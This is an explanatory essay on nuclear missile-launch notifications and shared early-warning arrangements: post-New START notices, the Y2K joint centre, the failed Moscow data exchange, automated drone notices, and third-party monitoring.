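New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits informally. The treaty had also required the two countries to notify each other when they moved nuclear weapons. They exchanged more than 25,000 notices, according to the nuclear analyst Matt Korda (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). If nearly all came in the treaty's first 12 years, when both sides were taking part, they averaged five or six a day.

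Most of this traffic stopped well before the treaty expired. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Local 10's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023) reports that the two sides had stopped exchanging their twice-yearly weapons data by the end of March. On 1 June, the United States stopped reporting the status and location of its weapons. The expiry therefore ended a legal duty that neither side was still meeting, and any revival would need a new agreement.

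Russia and the United States have continued to notify each other of missile launches. In June 2023, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that both countries would keep sending these notices under their 1988 agreement, TASS reports. On 12 May 2026, three months after New START expired, Russia tested its Sarmat long-range missile. The Kremlin said it had notified the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires*. A 1989 agreement on announcing strategic exercises also remains in force. Governments keep most compliance information confidential, but Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of the launch notices since 1988.

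Launch notices probably survived because they help the sender. A government that tests a missile doesn't want anyone to mistake the test for an attack, so it gains from giving notice even if its rival gives none. A notice that a missile has moved between bases mainly helps the rival check compliance with a treaty, so the sender has little reason to keep giving such notices once the treaty stops working.

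### How much notice China gives

Voluntary notice of missile tests can vary, as two recent Chinese launches show. In September 2024, China gave the United States and several others 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, according to FAS. Before a submarine launch in July 2026, it told Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea only several hours ahead, Eurasia Review reports. The State Department complained that the notice was late and had too few details.

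On 11 August, the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of all ballistic missile launches. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) lists the details each notice should include: the class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reports that Russia's foreign ministry also rejected it.

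China has a military reason to prefer short notice. Alberque and colleagues report that it has resisted a notification agreement with the United States because of concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering, although it has had one with Russia since 2009. With 24 hours' notice, a surveillance ship travelling at 20 knots can cover 480 nautical miles, but with four hours' notice it can cover only 80. Four hours is still enough to prevent a false alarm if the notice reaches the warning centre, which Norway's notice failed to do in 1995. An agreement that required less notice but more detail might therefore suit both sides, since knowing the number of missiles and their direction does more to prevent a misreading than another 20 hours of notice would.

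### The centre that opened and the one that did not

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin committed their countries to shared early warning in September 1998. They promised to continuously exchange information on the missile and space launches their warning systems detected, and to consider a joint centre.

The first joint American and Russian crews went on duty at the end of 1999, because both governments feared that computers would mishandle the date change to 2000. According to the Arms Control Association, the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, at an air force base in Colorado, was meant to stop either side from mistaking a computer fault for an attack. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators (Los Angeles Times, 2000). They watched data from NORAD and could pass their findings to Moscow over a secure telephone line. *U.S., Russia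 to Jointly Staff Missile Center* (Los Angeles Times) reports that officers in Russia could call their colleagues in Colorado if Russia's own warning system malfunctioned.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reports that nineteen Russian officers worked at the centre over the New Year, despite a bitter dispute about Russia's war in Chechnya. They are not known to have faced a false alarm. The centre showed that rivals could staff a warning room together during a political quarrel, but the crews worked from American data, so they did not compare two warning systems.

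In June 2000, Clinton and Putin agreed on a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) sets out three phases. In the first, each side would report the launches it detected of either country's long-range missiles and nearly all of their space rockets. The second would add their shorter-range missiles. The third would add other countries' missiles if they were heading for the United States or Russia, along with any launch that might confuse the other side's sensors. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would run the centre around the clock, supported by another 62 Russians.

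The centre never opened. In an account from about 2001, which Fox News (2015) carries under a later date, a Pentagon official blamed disputes over Russia's demands that the United States pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction. The agreement had postponed the tax question and barred construction until the two sides settled liability. Lawyers were still working on liability eight years after the signing, according to a leaked cable, the US State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008).

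Tax and liability only partly explain the long delay. The Bush administration, which took office in 2001, cared more about missile defence than joint risk reduction. Russia refused to carry out a companion agreement on launch notices while American missile defences in Europe went ahead. Talks continued under President Obama, but the governments abandoned the effort after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

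Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notification agreements last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the two sides lack shared security interests. The Colorado centre is a partial exception, since it was fairly intrusive and still opened on time. But it was temporary and used the host's building and equipment, which left much less to tax or argue about.

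### When a rival's data counts as confirmation

A rival's warning data is most useful when a third country is the suspected attacker. It is then close to an ideal second source, because it comes from different equipment and the rival has no obvious reason to lie. Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer whose timeline of a nuclear decision appears earlier, also studied how well the American and Russian warning systems would work together. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* quotes his finding that they would perform 20 to 70% better together than alone. For example, Russian radars could detect launches from the Middle East while American satellites watched from above.

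The same report is much weaker evidence when it comes from the suspected attacker. In the earlier example, silence from a second sensor cut the chance of attack from about 9% to about 0.1%, but only because that sensor would report 99% of real attacks. An attacker who controls the data can leave out its own missiles. If it would always do so, its feed would show nothing either way, and the chance of attack would stay at about 9%. If a real attack had a 50% chance of leaving some trace in the feed, silence would lower the chance of attack to about 5%. If a trace were 90% likely, silence would lower it to about 1%.

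Shared data can therefore fail in the case that matters most, and the Moscow centre had little protection against this. Its members would have supplied processed information, in near real time "if possible", without identifying the sensor. An American officer who received a Russian report could not have told whether it came from a radar or a satellite, or whether it was likely to contain the same errors as the American system.

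Raw data would be harder to forge than a short report, because thousands of readings would have to agree with the weather, the position of the sun and the satellites that both sides can track. If the data were sent continuously, stopping the feed would also raise suspicion. An attacker who spent months preparing false data could still get around both safeguards, but a clumsy forgery might give the victim extra warning.

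Reporting a launch is more useful than staying silent if the report includes something the receiver can check. If Russia reports that a missile will land in Kamchatka, American radar can soon show whether it is heading there, but a bare assurance that the missile is harmless contains nothing that radar could confirm.

### Notices from one machine to another

In a conflict between automated forces, a machine might have to give the first notice. A drone that fired by mistake, for instance, could transmit a standard message giving its identity, the time and place, and whether it had stopped firing. The Moscow centre's report form is a good model because it had only seven items, including the launch time, the missile's type and direction, and whether there was more than one missile.

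Such a notice would have to arrive within a few seconds to interrupt the drone battle described earlier. If it stopped the fighting after the third reply, that reply would have destroyed about three drones, compared with the 58 lost in the tenth.

A digital signature can show which device sent a notice, and a time stamp can stop an enemy from replaying an old one, but neither shows that the notice is true. An enemy who captured a drone might also be able to sign notices with its key until the owner cancelled the key.

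The receiving software could cause even more trouble if it automatically raised the alert level in response to a malfunction notice. The receiver's drones might then change position and set off the chain reaction that the notice was meant to prevent. Under a safer rule, a machine's notice could make the receiver's craft hold fire or call an officer, but could never authorise an attack or raise the alert level.

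Under that rule, however, an attacker could send a false notice to make its target hold fire. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles during a 60-second pause, so the pause would have to be short and end at once if the sender's craft kept approaching.

RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) suggests a way to decide which other responses software may start. Before acting on a machine's warning, leaders should ask whether the response is visible to others, is reversible, creates commitments that are hard to undo, or narrows later options. Software could safely wake an officer or point a camera at the suspect craft. It should not send ships out of port, because the rival would see them leave and might react before anyone understood the warning.

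### Exercises and cyber intrusions

Notice of a large autonomous exercise can be sent much more slowly. Under their 1989 agreement, the United States and Russia announce one major exercise with heavy bombers each year, at least 14 days ahead. A similar rule could cover exercises in which more than, say, 200 armed craft operate without each having its own pilot. The notice would give the dates, the area, the maximum number of craft and whether they would carry live weapons. If a rival then counted 800 drones in an exercise announced as having at most 500, it could ask about the extra 300.

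A state can use a genuine notice as cover for an attack, as when Russia described its build-up near Ukraine in early 2022 as exercises. This is a larger risk than forgery, which is a small one when diplomats have two weeks to confirm a notice. An attacker could easily evade a warning system that automatically ignored movements inside an announced exercise, so analysts should read these notices before anyone changes an alarm setting in response.

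Cyber-incident indicators, the traces by which defenders recognise an intrusion, need to be shared faster. They include internet addresses the attacker used and fingerprints of the attacker's files. Companies already exchange them automatically in common formats. To help against a worm that spread as fast as Slammer, they would have to arrive within about a minute, though a day might be soon enough for a slow espionage operation.

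Automatic exchange is dangerous because the receiver's software may block everything on the list. If a hostile sender hid the address of a satellite ground station among 999 genuine ones, the list would be 99.9% accurate but could still cut the receiver off from its own satellites. Software could block ordinary addresses automatically and have a person review those of protected systems. Even then, an honest sender would reveal what it had discovered, and an intruder who saw the list could switch to new tools. Rivals will probably share indicators about criminals more readily than about each other's spies, so this exchange would help least with the intrusions most likely to start a war. The 2026 incident channel could carry the more sensitive cases one at a time.

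### Monitoring by a third party

Real-time sharing already works among allies. In December 2023, the United States, Japan and South Korea activated a system for exchanging data on North Korean missiles (Chen, *U.S., Japan, South Korea Activate Missile Data Sharing System*). Each country links its radars to a common platform at an American headquarters, according to The Japan Times' *Japan, U.S. and South Korea to share missile warning data*. None of the three has a reason to hide a North Korean launch from the others. Between rivals, a neutral body might be able to supply data that neither side had filtered.

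France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at the United Nations in 1978, but neither superpower supported it. The closest working example of such an agency is the organisation set up for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which collects readings from more than 300 stations to detect nuclear tests. It gives member states the raw data and its own analysis, so governments can check its conclusions themselves. The Moscow centre's terms would not have allowed this.

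That network takes an hour or more to produce its first estimates, which is fast enough to help identify an explosion but too slow for missile warning. To provide that warning, a neutral body would need its own heat-detecting satellites and would have to report a launch within about a minute. Satellites that photograph a place every few hours could still check the size of an exercise or look for wreckage after a disputed battle.

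Commercial satellites would cost less, but their owners depend on governments. In March 2025, Washington temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. A state could also tamper with a monitoring station on its own soil or feed a satellite false signals. Overlapping sensors would make both harder, especially if each side could check their data against its own.

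A single false alarm from a trusted monitor could also set off both sides' automated responses at once. The monitor's first message should therefore describe only what its sensors detected, such as a bright heat source at a certain place and time, and leave governments to decide what it was. United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* makes a related argument for conflict-forecasting models that flag the cases they cannot classify, so that analysts know what to examine more closely.

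### What shared sensing gives away

The more useful shared data are, the more they reveal about the sensors. If a state fires 20 test missiles and its rival reports 15 of them, the state learns that the rival missed a quarter, and on which flight paths. North Korea already pays attention to such gaps. Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that after South Korea released incomplete information about a 2019 launch, a North Korean official mocked Seoul for failing to calculate the missile's range.

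Better sensing can also reveal targets. A satellite network that could detect every launch within seconds and follow moving vehicles might find missile trucks before they fired. An hour after a sighting, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres, but after five minutes it could only be within about 35. Data that recent would help an attacker destroy forces that were meant to survive a first strike, which would make waiting riskier. A shared system could therefore reduce false alarms and still give both sides more reason to strike first.

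Rivals can limit this danger by reporting events, such as missile launches, instead of the positions of their forces. Warning satellites detect launches anyway, and a warning exchange does not need to include missile trucks that have not fired. Rivals can also give approximate locations. The 1988 agreement requires only a general area for a missile launched from a submarine, and a notice about patrol drones could name a zone 50 kilometres wide.

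Governments could also share procedures, which reveal less than sensor data do. Hayes's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* suggests that nuclear-armed states tell each other how they manage errors in early warning. A rival would then know what checks an alarm must pass before it reaches a leader, which is close to what Schelling thought no inspector could observe. The rival would learn nothing about where the radars are weak, but it might learn how long the checks take and time an attack to arrive before they finish.
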